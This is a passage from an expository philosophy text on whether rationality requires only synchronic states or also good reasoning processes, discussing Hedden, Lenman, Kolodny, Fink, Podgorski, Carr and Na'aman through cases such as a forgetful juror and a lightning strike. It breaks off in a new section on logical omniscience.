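| Stage | Juror's evidence about the van | Synchronic conditionalization | Ordinary conditionalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the first witness | First testimony | 0.8 | 0.8 |
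| After forgetting | None | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| After the second witness | Second testimony | 0.8 | 0.94 |

The rules diverge when the juror forgets. Under ordinary conditionalization, a person changes her credences only when she learns something, and the juror has learned nothing about the van, so her credence stays at 0.8. Hedden considers this absurd. Suppose someone is certain today that she had cereal for breakfast. Years from now she will have no memory of it, but she will have learned nothing that bears on it either, so the rule would require her to remain certain. Hedden argues that if the rule doesn't apply to forgetting, it can't be a complete account of how people ought to change their minds.

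If the juror had never forgotten the first testimony, both rules would give 0.94 after the second. The rules agree as long as a person only gains evidence, because conditionalizing P on the first testimony and then on the second gives the same result as conditionalizing it on both together. Hedden can thus explain why rational people's opinions are usually stable without requiring them to be. Each day's opinions match that day's evidence, which usually changes slowly.

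How much the juror forgets makes a difference. Suppose she forgets the witness but remembers that she was once 80 per cent confident, and has no reason to think she was irrational. She then has evidence of what her better-informed earlier self believed, so by Hedden's principle of deference her credence should be 0.8. Many everyday beliefs seem to be like this, since people remember what they concluded but not why.

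For Hedden, the right credence is the one that fits a person's present evidence, even if a different one would be more accurate. The case in which the juror forgets everything illustrates this. Her present evidence then supports a credence of 0.5. Jurors who stayed at 0.8 after forgetting the first witness would, on average, be closer to the truth, because such witnesses are right four times out of five whether or not anyone remembers them. Hedden calls forgetting unfortunate but not irrational.

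Forgetting can also cost the juror money. While her credence that the van turned left is 0.8, she regards 80p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it did. After she forgets, she regards 50p as fair, so a dealer can sell her the ticket for 80p and later buy it back for 50p. She loses 30p whichever way the van went, and a dealer who knows she will forget can be sure of the profit in advance. David Lewis used a more elaborate set of bets to argue that anyone who violates ordinary conditionalization can be made to lose money in this way and is therefore irrational.

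Hedden compares such cases to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do what they judge best and both end up worse off than if neither had done it. If two jurors shared their money and only one of them had heard the witness, the dealer could sell the ticket to her and buy it back from the other without either juror being irrational. Hedden sees the forgetful juror's earlier and later selves in the same way. His answer will convince only those who already think of these selves as two agents, but he needs to show only that Lewis's argument depends on treating them as one.

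Lenman objects that synchronic conditionalization, because it uses the uniquely rational prior, basically tells people to have the credences they rationally ought to have, given their evidence. Hedden admits that all attempts to single out such a prior by a few formal principles have failed, and supposes that other constraints, such as a preference for simpler and more explanatory hypotheses, narrow the choice to one. The figure of 0.5 in the van example was stipulated. For most real questions nobody can say what P is, so the rule may correctly describe a rational credence without helping anyone find it.

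### Two arguments for Synchronicity

Hedden bases one of his arguments for Synchronicity on internalism, which he takes to be the idea that being rational means believing and behaving sensibly, given one's perspective on the world.

1. What a person ought to believe at a time depends on her perspective at that time.
2. Her perspective at a time consists of her mental states at that time.
3. So what she ought to believe at a time depends only on her mental states at that time.

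On this view, her past beliefs and the reliability of her memory can matter only by affecting her present state of mind. The second premise does not require that she can always tell what state of mind she is in. Timothy Williamson thinks a person's evidence is everything she knows, but Hedden points out that even Williamson could accept the argument, because he regards knowing as a mental state. Goldman would presumably reject the first premise, because the reliability of the process behind a belief need not be part of the believer's perspective.

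Hedden supports the argument with a case from Frank Arntzenius. A fair coin decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, the guardians will replace her memory of the voyage with a false memory of the mountains when she arrives. She goes by the mountains, so the guardians leave her memory alone. On the road she is rightly certain of her route. Once she arrives, she should be only 50 per cent confident that she came by the mountains, because she would now seem to remember them whichever way she had come. But she has learned nothing new about her route, so under ordinary conditionalization she would stay certain. A follower of Williamson might say that she still knows how she came. Hedden replies that she has lost this knowledge, because she would have held the same belief falsely if the coin had landed the other way.

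The argument's implication about prejudice is harder to accept. Suppose a man's racial bias makes him want to believe something and causes him to forget all the evidence against it, so that his remaining evidence supports the belief. Hedden holds that the belief is now rational, although the man is irrational while he has the bias. If he later loses the bias, neither he nor his belief need be irrational. Hedden distinguishes this from ordinary motivated reasoning, in which someone ignores evidence he still has, so that his belief conflicts with his total evidence.

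Hedden argues that forgetting is not in general irrational, and he doesn't see why its cause should matter if the man is unaware of it. He adds that nobody would call the belief irrational if the bias had destroyed the evidence by setting off a seizure. That comparison seems weaker, because the seizure makes the causal chain deviant, like the spilled tea that led from seeing Sylvia to a belief about a sore leg. Critics can say that the bias is to blame only when it works in the normal way. Hedden doubts that anyone can explain the difference between normal and deviant chains informatively, but causal theories of basing need the same distinction, so many philosophers will think that there must be a difference.

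His other argument for Synchronicity concerns personal identity.

1. Under a diachronic principle such as ordinary conditionalization, what a person ought to believe now depends on what the same person believed earlier.
2. So to apply the principle to her, one must first know which earlier person she is.
3. But one can know what she ought to believe without knowing this, provided one knows her present evidence.
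4. So diachronic principles of this kind are not requirements of rationality.

The case for the third premise involves a malfunctioning teletransporter. Pre steps into it in New York. The machine scans and vaporizes her body, and at the same moment produces two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre has become Lefty, Righty, both or neither. Now suppose that Pre was the juror and had just heard the first witness. Lefty and Righty both seem to remember the testimony, and apparently each should be 80 per cent confident that the van turned left. We can see this without settling the dispute about identity. But if Lefty is not Pre, then under ordinary conditionalization Pre's credences do not constrain Lefty's, as if Lefty had just come into existence.

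A defender of diachronic principles could replace identity with psychological continuity, a relation of memory and character that both duplicates bear to Pre. Hedden objects that continuity comes in degrees, and doubts that any plausible version of conditionalization could take those degrees into account. He also asks why continuity with an earlier person should affect what someone ought to believe, since it is generally not evidence about the matter in question. Both objections are strongest against rules that, like conditionalization, ignore what connects a person's credences at different times. Podgorski argues that neither argument for Synchronicity affects requirements on causal processes such as reasoning.

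### An agent with no need to reason

Reasoning takes time, so any norms for it must be diachronic. In *Doxastic Processes and Responsibility*, chapter 10 of his book, Hedden argues that a theory of ideal rationality need not include such norms. Drawing partly on Lenman's account of the chapter, we can set out his argument in three steps.

1. A theory of rationality states what any rational being, of whatever kind, must satisfy.
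2. An ideal agent could satisfy all of this without reasoning.
3. So norms of reasoning are not part of what rationality itself requires, but are aids for limited thinkers.

The first premise excludes anything people need only because of how humans happen to be. The second premise depends on Synchronicity. If rationality requires only that an agent have the right attitudes at each moment, an agent that always has them meets every requirement of rationality, no matter how it got them. Such an agent would gain nothing by doing the divider's divisions.

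Hedden treats other useful traits the same way. Lenman reports that Hedden compares stable intentions to a good memory, because a person is better off with either but not irrational without it. Hedden also thinks separate norms for gathering evidence are superfluous. Suppose a juror could easily check a street plan that would show whether vans can turn left at the junction. Given what she now believes and how much she cares about the verdict, checking is already the sensible choice, so she doesn't need a further rule that she should look for more evidence.

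But the conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. Suppose rationality requires anyone who reasons not to use Lacy's rule, which leads from any two premises to any conclusion. An ideal agent who never reasons never breaks this requirement, just as someone who never plays cards never cheats at them. So it could be a requirement that every rational being must satisfy, even though some satisfy it without reasoning. To rule this out, Hedden needs to add that synchronic requirements fully explain what is wrong with Lacy's rule. He can say that the rule generally leads to beliefs that the evidence does not support, and that nothing else is wrong with it. Someone who holds the constitutive view will say that something else is wrong with it.

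*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one diachronic norm for reasoning, a norm to fill in the details of partial plans. Suppose someone decides in January to visit her sister in June but never chooses a train. There may be no day in spring on which it is irrational to leave the choice open, but by June she has clearly gone wrong. Even an ideal agent with unlimited computation could not complete the plan in January if the railway does not publish its timetable until April. Hedden could try to explain her mistake by appealing to her beliefs and aims on each day, which determine whether it is still worth waiting and at some point no longer favour it. The article itself explores a possible synchronic approach to such plans.

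Whether a standard that only an ideal agent could meet applies to people at all is a further question, which the argument leaves open.

### Derivative and instrumental

The coin-tosser's belief fits her evidence but isn't well founded, which seems to be a problem for a theory that looks only at people's attitudes at a single time. Hedden describes doxastic justification as believing what one ought to believe, for the reasons that make it what one ought to believe. The coin-tosser believes what she ought to, but not for those reasons. Since this description presupposes that there is something she ought to believe, he takes propositional justification to be fundamental and doxastic justification to be derivative. So even if well-foundedness depends on a belief's history, he can still hold that all the fundamental norms are synchronic.

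In the article he hopes to do without the history of a person's credences. He imagines an agent who wakes up after a blow to the head with exactly the credences she ought to have, and agrees that she is not doxastically justified in having them. But he suggests that philosophers could explain basing by a person's present dispositions, such as her disposition to have different credences given different evidence. Schönherr's juror Judy has such dispositions, since she would change her mind if her evidence changed, but the agent with the head injury may have none.

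A notion is derivative if explaining it requires a more basic notion, whereas something is instrumental if it matters because of what it helps to bring about. The notion of a grandmother is derivative from that of a mother, because a grandmother is a parent's mother, but being a grandmother is not a means to being a mother. Coffee may help the divider reach the right belief, which would make it instrumental to that belief, but one can explain what coffee is without mentioning beliefs.

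In Hedden's theory, doxastic justification is derivative whether or not it is useful. Reasoning is instrumental because it helps limited thinkers reach the right attitudes. The norms of reasoning that Hedden allows for in his reply to Podgorski would therefore be derivative.

Turri's juror Miss Improper is a problem for Hedden's description of doxastic justification, because she believes the right thing for the right reasons but relied on tea leaves to get from the reasons to the belief. If her belief is not doxastically justified, the description needs a further condition about using reasons well. Hedden could again say that a way of using reasons is good if it generally leads to beliefs that the evidence supports, and doxastic justification would remain derivative. Turri's positive proposal is a more serious threat, because if people have propositional justification because they have good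 ways of coming to believe things, Hedden has the order of explanation backwards.

### Professor Instinct and Professor Lucky

Lenman sums up Hedden's view of rationality as "Get it right, never mind how!" and tests it with the example of two professors who always get it right.

Professor Instinct never reasons about anything. His designer gave him such good instincts that he reliably believes what the rational prior supports, given his evidence, and decides as he should. He does not know what the prior is and does not need to. Lenman finds it a little odd to call him rational, since people usually contrast reason with instinct, but is willing to allow it.

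If Professor Instinct is not rational, the second premise of the ideal-agent argument is false, because a being could then have all the right attitudes and still fall short for lack of reasoning. But Hedden can accept that Instinct is rational. Instinct's beliefs would have been different if his evidence had been different. People also form many beliefs without reasoning. A pedestrian who sees a bus and steps back onto the pavement has not inferred that there is a bus, and nobody considers her belief less rational as a result. So the case seems to help Hedden, since it describes in some detail how an agent could manage without reasoning.

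Professor Lucky, unlike Instinct, has no reliable mechanism for arriving at the right attitudes. She is a randomizer, and Lenman points out that nearly all possible randomizers would do very badly, but she is one of the very few who never make a mistake. If a reliable mechanism is only a means to the right attitudes, she needs one no more than someone whose house never catches fire needs fire insurance. Yet Lenman says that Lucky is surely not rational.

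Lucky's case is an objection to Hedden's version of the first premise. He says that a theory of rationality states what any rational being must satisfy, which is having the right attitudes at each moment. Lucky satisfies this requirement, so if she is not rational, Hedden has left something out. But the case doesn't show that he has left out reasoning. Professor Instinct doesn't reason either, and he seems to have what Lucky lacks, which is a non-accidental connection between his evidence and his beliefs.

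Hedden (2017) responded to Lenman's objections in *Replies to Döring and Eker, Snedegar and Lenman*, but his earlier article can also be used to answer them. That article suggests that an agent is rational to the extent that she tends to have beliefs that are both propositionally and doxastically justified. Lucky's beliefs are propositionally justified, because her evidence supports them, but like those of the agent with the head injury, they are not doxastically justified. She also has no tendency to get things right, even though she always does. Hedden can therefore agree with Lenman that she is not a rational agent, and he can explain this without appealing to her history, because at every moment of her life she lacks a disposition to believe what her evidence supports.

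This is a good answer to the charge that Hedden must call Lucky rational, but it makes his instrumental view harder to defend. He has to say why it matters that she lacks the disposition. He cannot say that she would have had better beliefs with it, because her beliefs were already right. He might appeal to the purposes of the concept of rationality, which, as Lenman reports his view, include evaluating people and predicting what they will think and do. Nobody could predict that Lucky will be right tomorrow, and in ordinary life anyone who formed beliefs as she does would soon be wrong. That explains why people have a concept of rationality that excludes her. A defender of the constitutive view will say that the concept excludes her because something is wrong with how she thinks, and that this would be true even if nobody needed to predict anything.

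Lenman thinks the instrumental view is less plausible for decisions than for beliefs. Belief aims at truth, so it makes some sense to judge beliefs by whether they are right. But people value making their own decisions, and many would refuse to hand them all to an outside agency, even one that chose perfectly for them. Hedden could reply that running one's own life may be valuable without being required by rationality. He says something similar about promises, which seem to bind a person because she is the one who made them. One of his suggestions is that this is a matter of morality that a theory of rationality need not account for.

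## The case that good reasoning is part of being rational

The cases of Professor Lucky and Professor Instinct don't show that there are rational requirements on reasoning itself, because Lucky's beliefs aren't connected to her evidence and Instinct's are connected to the evidence without reasoning. Niko Kolodny holds that at least some rational requirements do govern processes such as reasoning, and he is inclined to think that all of them do.

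Fink reports two of Kolodny's reasons. First, when people call someone irrational, they often mean how she changed her beliefs, or failed to, and not only what she believes at the moment. Second, requirements are supposed to guide people, so they have to call for some response. Forming an intention is a response to one's situation, but Kolodny questions how merely not being in a state of conflict could be one, so he doubts that state requirements are really requirements.

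### Two ways out of a conflict

A man with a toothache believes he ought to see a dentist but doesn't intend to. Philosophers who agree that this is irrational disagree about how to state the requirement he breaks.

- Narrow scope: if he believes that he ought to see a dentist, then rationality requires him to intend to see one.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if he believes that he ought to see a dentist, he intends to see one.

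The two requirements differ in how much of the sentence falls under "rationality requires". Under the narrow-scope requirement, if the man has the belief, he must have the intention. Under the wide-scope requirement, he must only avoid having the belief without the intention, which he could also do by giving up the belief. Broome favours wide scope. The traveller who believed that there were no Sunday ferries faced a wide-scope requirement, because she could meet it either by drawing the conclusion or by dropping a premise.

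Kolodny thinks this dispute is empty if the requirements govern states. A man who has the belief without the intention breaks both versions, and a man who has both attitudes satisfies both. The only difference, a minor one, concerns people who don't believe that they ought to see a dentist. They automatically satisfy the wide-scope requirement, whereas the narrow-scope requirement doesn't apply to them.

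If the requirements govern processes, the dispute is about which way of resolving the conflict is rational. Suppose the man gives up his belief that he ought to go to the dentist because he doesn't want to go. This resolves the conflict, but he has reasoned backwards, from what he intends to what he ought to do. Kolodny's own requirement rules this out, because anyone who believes that he ought to do something and doesn't intend to do it must form the intention on the basis of that belief. The man may still reconsider his grounds for the belief and give it up if he finds them poor, but then he does so because of the evidence, not because he lacks the intention.

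Suppose the man believes, without good grounds, that he ought to pull the tooth himself with pliers. Kolodny's requirement still applies, so rationality requires him to intend to do it. If people always had a reason to do what rationality requires, he would have a reason to intend to use the pliers, and he would have created it just by holding an unfounded belief. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping. A wide-scope requirement avoids it because it rules out only the combination of having the belief and lacking the intention, and a reason to avoid that combination is not a reason to use the pliers.

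Kolodny avoids bootstrapping in another way, by denying that people have a reason to do something just because rationality requires it. So he can hold that reasoning well is part of being rational while leaving open why anyone should be rational. Fink, in *The Function of Normative Process-Requirements* (2012), doubts that process requirements must be narrow in scope. If he is right, someone could accept them without facing the bootstrapping problem.

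### Whether anyone can satisfy a process requirement

Broome complained that some of Kolodny's supposed process requirements mention no process, such as the requirement to intend to do something if you believe there is conclusive reason to do it. Fink tries a definition that would rescue Kolodny, on which a process requirement is one that a person can satisfy only by going through a process. A man with toothache who doesn't yet intend to see a dentist has to change to have that intention, so for him this requirement would qualify. But he must also end up with the intention, so a matching definition would make it a state requirement too. Fink therefore classifies requirements by their content. A requirement to intend to see a dentist is a state requirement, and a requirement to form that intention is a process requirement.

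In his 2011 paper, Fink argues that nobody could satisfy a process requirement, such as a requirement to form an intention to visit Bratislava. A person can't form an intention she already has, just as she can't drive to New York if she is already there. If rationality requires only what people can do, the requirement applies to her only while she lacks the intention. But throughout that time she is breaking it, because she hasn't yet formed the intention, and once she forms it the requirement no longer applies. Since rationality can't include a requirement that nobody can satisfy, Fink concludes that it includes no process requirements.

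A year later he gave up the assumption that a person satisfies such a requirement only by completing the process. He now holds that she satisfies it for as long as she is successfully forming the intention. His earlier argument also does not apply to requirements on how to carry out a process. Podgorski (2017) defends requirements of this kind in *Rational Delay*. In one of his examples, someone considering whether a claim is true must take into account only the evidence for and against it. A thinker can satisfy this requirement from the moment she starts considering the claim.

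Although Fink now accepts process requirements, he rejects both of Kolodny's reasons for them. In one of his examples, someone believes that she ought to exercise but is too lazy to form the intention. Her laziness explains why she is irrational, but if rationality is a matter of coherence among attitudes, it doesn't require her not to be lazy. So even if a person's failure to do something explains her irrationality, it doesn't follow that rationality requires her to do it. As for guidance, a requirement not to have contradictory intentions is only about states, but it can guide someone through the process of dropping one of the intentions.

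Fink also thinks that Kolodny goes too far in suggesting that all rational requirements are process requirements. If they were, no requirement to change her attitudes would apply to a fully rational person, who has nothing to correct, so she would satisfy no requirements of rationality. That seems wrong, because the requirement not to kill still applies to a perfectly moral person, and she satisfies it.

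Fink's own argument for process requirements is about Jack and Jim, whose neighbours are screaming for help because their house is about to burn down. Morality requires both men to intend to help, and neither has the intention yet. Jack is deliberately forming it, while Jim is unmoved, and they are otherwise alike. Fink thinks that Jack deserves some credit for this and is already more moral than Jim. He also assumes that if the same requirements apply to two people, one can be more moral only by satisfying a requirement that the other doesn't. The only candidate is a requirement to form the intention, which Jack satisfies while he is forming it.

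Schneider (2021), in *An Analysis of Fink's Argument in Favour of Normative Process-Requirements*, replies that state requirements can account for any difference between the two men. Jack probably reasons in several steps. He might intend to promote happiness, believe that helping people in danger promotes it, and so come to intend to help people in danger. He would then combine this intention with his belief that his neighbours are in danger, and come to intend to help them. After the first step, he has an intention that Jim lacks. A moral requirement to intend to help people in danger is a state requirement, and it explains why Jack deserves more credit.

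This leaves only the case in which Jack has started but hasn't yet reached any new mental state. Schneider argues that whatever is going on in Jack then is processing he can't be aware of or decide to stop. Jim has the same mental states, capacities and dispositions, so it is luck that this processing has begun in Jack and not in Jim. Schneider finds it implausible to give Jack moral credit for it. Fink stipulated that Jack acts deliberately, but it is hard to see how Jack could do so without some mental state that Jim lacks, such as an intention to make up his mind.

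Schneider's reply works well against the example, but it relies on treating a process as a series of states, and those states can be present without the process. If a hypnotist planted in Jim the intention to help people in danger, and Jim drew no conclusion from it, he would also meet the extra state requirement without being on his way to helping anyone.

### Zeno's arrow

Podgorski's reply to Hedden depends on the difference between a process and a series of states. Podgorski accepts the conclusion of Hedden's argument from internalism, that what a person ought to believe at a given time depends only on her mental states at that time. But he objects to the further conclusion that rationality imposes no diachronic requirements, which he compares to Zeno's paradox of the arrow.

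Zeno's argument that an arrow in flight never moves fails because an arrow moves over an interval. He showed only that there is no instant at which it moves, since at each instant it occupies a space of its own size. Similarly, there may be requirements that people can break only over an interval, as with a policeman's order "Don't move!" To exclude such requirements, Hedden would need to add that rationality demands only the right attitudes at each moment, and his argument doesn't support that.

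Internalists can accept requirements on intervals and keep their main idea if they say that how rational someone is during an interval depends only on her mental states during that interval. Podgorski notes that even conditionalization would escape Hedden's argument if we restated it as a rule about which changes of confidence are rational. He prefers requirements on processes, because a rule about changes would treat a change caused by a lucky lightning strike the same as one caused by good reasoning.

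Requirements on processes also help Podgorski with Hedden's argument from personal identity. To apply them to Lefty, we need to know how the mental states of Pre, who stepped into the teletransporter, caused Lefty's, but not whether Lefty is Pre. Hedden had asked why psychological continuity with an earlier person should affect what someone ought to believe, and how a rule could allow for degrees of continuity. Podgorski answers that continuity is a matter of causal connections between mental states. Process requirements govern patterns of such connections, so when the degree of continuity differs, the requirements have a different pattern to apply to.

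Zeno's arrow shows only that diachronic requirements are possible. Hedden could still say that they are unnecessary, because we know everything about a person's rationality once we know whether each of her time-slices believes what its evidence supports. Podgorski's other cases are counterexamples to this claim.

### Minnie's promise

Podgorski imagines a friend, Minnie, who promises to come to his birthday party. She is a pathological liar who enjoys breaking promises, so her promise would normally be an excellent reason to think she won't come. But she is also superstitious, and always keeps promises made on the thirteenth of the month for fear of a curse. Today is the thirteenth. Podgorski knows all this and starts to make up his mind about whether she will come. This takes some time, even for a quick thinker, and at exactly the moment he finishes, he will forget what day it is.

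At that moment, his remaining evidence supports the belief that Minnie will stay away. Podgorski thinks it would still be rational for him to form the belief that she will come. To have formed the opposite belief by then, he would have had to ignore compelling evidence while he still had it. Podgorski accepts that the thinker may have to drop his belief from then on, but the thinker has not yet had a chance to react to losing the evidence.

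In a second version, he knows he is about to forget the date. He can either use everything he now knows or deliberately form the belief that will fit the weaker evidence he will have later, although he has every reason to think it false. Podgorski considers the second option bizarre.

Both versions are meant to refute one explanation of why it is rational to form beliefs, which is that people form new beliefs to match what their evidence supports at the time. Podgorski's belief about Minnie can't match his evidence, because by the time he has the belief, his evidence supports the opposite.

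Hedden finds the cases unconvincing, and a synchronist has possible replies to both versions. In the first, she can say that the belief is unsupported when it arrives but that Podgorski is not to blame, just as a driver whose light turns red too late to brake has gone through a red light but is not to blame. In the second, she can say that Podgorski has evidence that Minnie will come at each moment before he forgets, and that each step of his reasoning is sensible given what he knows at the time. This would explain why he reasons as he does by looking only at single moments.

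### Lightning strikes twice

Podgorski's third case challenges this way of dividing reasoning into moments. In one world, agent A gets new evidence and reasons well from it to a new belief. In another world, lightning strikes two agents, B1 and B2, once each.

| Agent | First half of the reasoning | Second half of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gets the evidence and starts to reason from it | Finishes reasoning and forms the belief |
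| B1 | Gets the evidence and starts to reason from it | Lightning makes her forget the evidence and stop |
| B2 | Is not reasoning about the matter | Lightning gives her the evidence and puts her brain in the state of someone halfway through, and she goes on to form the belief |

The first half of B1's history followed by the second half of B2's gives the same series of momentary states that A went through. So if only momentary states mattered to rationality, whatever A achieved would also have happened in the second world. But A formed a belief in response to her evidence, and nobody in the second world did, because B1 never formed the belief and the evidence did not help cause B2's. Podgorski concludes that forming a belief in response to evidence is an event whose rationality does not reduce to the rationality of its instantaneous parts.

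The case therefore applies more broadly than the one about Minnie. Even if synchronic requirements could explain which belief Podgorski should form about the party, they would leave out whether anybody had responded to the evidence.

### Existing and being fundamental

Philosophers can draw two conclusions from these cases, and often do so without distinguishing them. One is that process requirements exist, meaning that people can reason well or badly in ways that a list of their attitudes at each moment would leave out. The other is that these requirements are fundamental, meaning that we can't explain them by appealing to the attitudes people ought to have.

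Reasoning could be subject to standards even if those standards derive from the standards for answers. Cooking is similar. Following a recipe takes time, and a cook can do it badly even if the dish turns out well by luck, so there are standards for cooking as well as for dishes. But a recipe is good because it tends to produce good dishes, so the standards for cooking derive from the standards for dishes.

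Hedden takes a similar position in his 2016 reply. He allows that Podgorski's general challenge might give us reason to accept requirements on processes, provided that they derive from synchronic ones. He proposes that a pattern of reasoning is rational only insofar as it tends to lead people to better satisfy the synchronic requirements.

This lets Hedden agree that only A reasoned well from start to finish in the lightning case. A carried out a pattern of reasoning that tends to lead people to beliefs their evidence supports, and B1 carried out half of it. What happened to B2 started with a lightning strike, which seldom leads people to such beliefs. But Hedden then has to give up any claim that momentary states settle everything about rationality, because we can't tell whether someone carried out the pattern without knowing what caused what. The case refutes that claim, but it doesn't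 show that process requirements are fundamental.

Comparing A with B2 would show that good reasoning is part of being rational if A still seemed more rational when both ways of arriving at the belief worked equally well. Imagine a valley where lightning, for some unknown reason, always gives its victims good evidence and leaves them halfway through sound reasoning from it. By Hedden's test, being struck there is as good a start as A's. Someone who thinks B2 would still have done less than A, because the evidence didn't prompt her reasoning, values responding to evidence for its own sake. Anyone who sees no such shortfall will side with Hedden. The choice is much like the one about the juror who trusted an astrologer without knowing that the astrologer secretly read the court transcripts.

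The lightning case also bears on Hedden's hope of explaining basing by a person's present dispositions. B2 ends up in the same state of mind as A, so she is equally disposed to change her mind if she loses the evidence. If such dispositions were enough, her resulting belief would be as well founded as A's, even though the evidence did nothing to produce it. Schönherr could accept this conclusion, since he thinks the same of Judy, the juror whose verdict was caused by a moustache. Anyone who holds that a belief can rest only on the reason that produced it must reject this conclusion.

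### Rational delay

Podgorski's *Rational Delay* makes a more ambitious argument that rational requirements do not directly govern attitudes at all. Na'aman sets out this argument in detail in *Emotions and Process Rationality* (2021). Podgorski begins with a simple synchronic requirement that a person must have an attitude at a given time if her reasons at that time favour it, and must not have it if they disfavour it.

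A juror hears a witness refute the defendant's alibi and needs ten seconds to work out how this affects the case. During those ten seconds she has reasons for a new belief but doesn't yet hold it, so she is breaking the requirement even though she is doing what a good juror should. A faster juror would break it for a shorter time, and only a juror whose beliefs changed at the same instant as her reasons would never break it. Podgorski denies that such a juror would be responding to her reasons, because a response comes after what it responds to.

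One could defend the requirement by saying that the juror doesn't have the new reason until she can act on it. There would then be no gap between having the reason and having the belief. Na'aman answers that the objection needs only a good number of cases in which people have a reason before anyone could reasonably expect them to have formed the belief. The juror's case seems to be one, since she has heard and understood the witness.

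A more natural repair is to build the delay into the requirement: if a person's reasons at one time favour an attitude, she must have the attitude at some appropriate later time. It is hard to say how much later. Our juror still counts as irrational if the limit is five seconds, but with a limit of an hour, someone who could have finished in ten seconds can spend the hour avoiding the thought and not count as irrational.

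Na'aman, citing Benjamin Kiesewetter, considers the suggestion that the limit should depend on what is psychologically possible. But circumstances can make any limit wrong. A juror who faints after three seconds hasn't become irrational by the eleventh second, and she may never finish, through no fault of her own. We could add exceptions for her abilities and circumstances until the requirement always gave the right result, but Podgorski thinks it would then be uninformative. It might be true, but only as a consequence of requirements on how she should reason.

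Podgorski therefore proposes that the requirements apply to the reasoning and contain no time limits. Whether a delay is irrational depends on the reason for it. A juror who takes a week because she keeps going back over the testimony in the hope of a different answer has reasoned badly, but she has done nothing wrong if the delay is due to the court adjourning. He calls any regular patterns in rational people's attitudes "the shadows cast by properly functioning processes". He allows for one possible exception, a requirement not to hold a self-contradictory belief.

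Na'aman suspects that the argument doesn't establish this much. He is not sure that we can trace every badly timed change of mind to a fault in the process, and he thinks process requirements may themselves be vague about when they apply. He draws only the weaker conclusion that some fundamental requirements govern processes.

Podgorski also concedes that the argument has little force against anyone who regards rational requirements as ideals beyond human reach, as Hedden does. In Hedden's view, an ideal agent's beliefs always match its evidence, whether or not they respond to it. He can accept that the juror falls short of this ideal for ten seconds, and add that her reasoning is the best way for someone like her to bring her beliefs into line with her evidence. So the argument from delay is strongest against philosophers who want synchronic requirements that ordinary people could meet.

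### Throwing evidence away

Jennifer Carr argues in *Don't Stop Believing* that time-slice views permit people to discard evidence, an objection that doesn't depend on how fast people think. Suppose a scientist has a year of measurements that support a theory. One morning, for no reason, she loses all memory of the measurements, and at the same moment her confidence in the theory falls to the level her remaining evidence supports. Her confidence fits her evidence both before and after the change, so she never breaks a synchronic requirement.

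If the scientist had deliberately taken a pill to forget, Hedden could say that taking it was foolish, given what she believed and wanted at the time. He can't say that when she makes no choice, so he would have to treat her loss as he treats forgetting in general, as a misfortune but not a failure of rationality. This seems right if a fever caused the loss. It is less convincing if her mind regularly drops evidence for no reason, because then something seems to be wrong with how she manages her beliefs, even though her beliefs at any given moment are rational.

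Podgorski raises a related difficulty about people whose opinions fluctuate wildly, such as Hedden's physicist Fickle Frank. Hedden's explanation of what is wrong with Frank assumes that Frank's evidence stays the same while his opinions change. But if Frank's evidence consists of what he believes, it changes whenever his beliefs do. If it consists of what he knows, his wavering may destroy some of it. And if it consists only of his present experiences, it is too little to justify much of what a physicist believes. Hedden needs a kind of evidence that can support people's beliefs but that they can't gain or lose just by thinking strangely, and Podgorski doesn't see an obvious candidate.

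Even if Carr is right, it doesn't follow that there are requirements on reasoning. A rule that people must keep their confidence unless they learn something relevant would count the scientist as irrational, and that rule relates her states at two times without mentioning how she got from one to the other. Na'aman classes Carr with those who accept diachronic requirements on states alongside synchronic ones. Carr's objection counts against Hedden's claim that all fundamental requirements are synchronic, but it isn't enough to support the constitutive view.

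### Grief, jokes and the ideal agent

Hedden's reply to the argument from delay relies on the idea that a perfectly rational agent would not need to reason. Na'aman argues that the corresponding idea about emotions is utterly implausible. Someone who learns that a person she loved has died usually grieves for a long time before she accepts the death. If the emotional process were only a means to the right final state, the ideal response would be to accept the death as soon as she heard of it. Most people would not consider that better than grieving, or even recognize it as acceptance.

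His argument concerns whether emotions are fitting and whether they are warranted. An emotion is fitting when its object merits it, as danger merits fear. It is warranted when it would be fitting if things were as they appear to the person. Philosophers usually assume that both depend only on the emotion and its object at a given time. This makes it puzzling how amusement and grief could fade without becoming unfitting, since a joke is just as funny the fifth time and a death is just as great a loss after ten years.

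Some philosophers have looked for a change in the object of grief that would make it fitting to stop grieving, and others have concluded that stopping never becomes fitting. Na'aman suggests instead that the fading of grief may be part of the fitting response. Similarly, an audience can stop applauding a fine performance without changing its mind about it, and how long it should keep applauding depends partly on how long it already has.

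The argument from delay is stronger for emotions. A juror who formed her belief instantly would at least have the right belief, but someone who laughed the instant a joke reached her, before she could have taken it in, would hardly be laughing at the joke. Many emotions can therefore come too early as well as too late. Other emotions need a certain history. Relief isn't fitting for someone who was never worried, and Na'aman thinks that guilt about a serious wrong may fade only as a result of making amends.

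A synchronist could reply that the history matters only because people remember it. Suppose a widow wakes up with detailed but false memories of two years of mourning, and feels calm. Her calm seems reasonable from her perspective, and Hedden could say that her present state of mind is enough to warrant it. Na'aman's view seems to imply that her calm is neither fitting nor rational, because it didn't come out of grief. One could also suspect that the objection to skipping grief is really moral, and that someone who skips it fails the dead person without being irrational. Na'aman says he is setting moral questions aside, but he calls the idea of leaping over grief "ethically dubious", and the two kinds of criticism are hard to separate in this example.

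If Na'aman's argument succeeds, some fundamental rational requirements govern processes, and Hedden's general thesis is false. But that would not settle the dispute about belief. Na'aman allows that the instrumental view may have some plausibility for reasoning, and that an ideal agent who moves from one rational belief to another without reasoning is far easier to accept than one who never grieves. A philosopher could therefore agree with Na'aman about the widow and with Hedden about the divider, whose thousands of divisions would have been worth skipping if he could have known the answer without them.

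## Thinkers with limited time and memory

Hedden's ideal agent could skip the divisions, but the thinker who did them had no other way to find out whether 2^31 − 1 is prime. People want to know how they ought to think, and it isn't obvious that they can learn this from facts about an agent with unlimited time and memory.

### Certain of every theorem

A thinker's credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. One of these laws is that if A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply it to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it could not have been false, so it follows from anything at all, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent thinker must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same goes for our prime:

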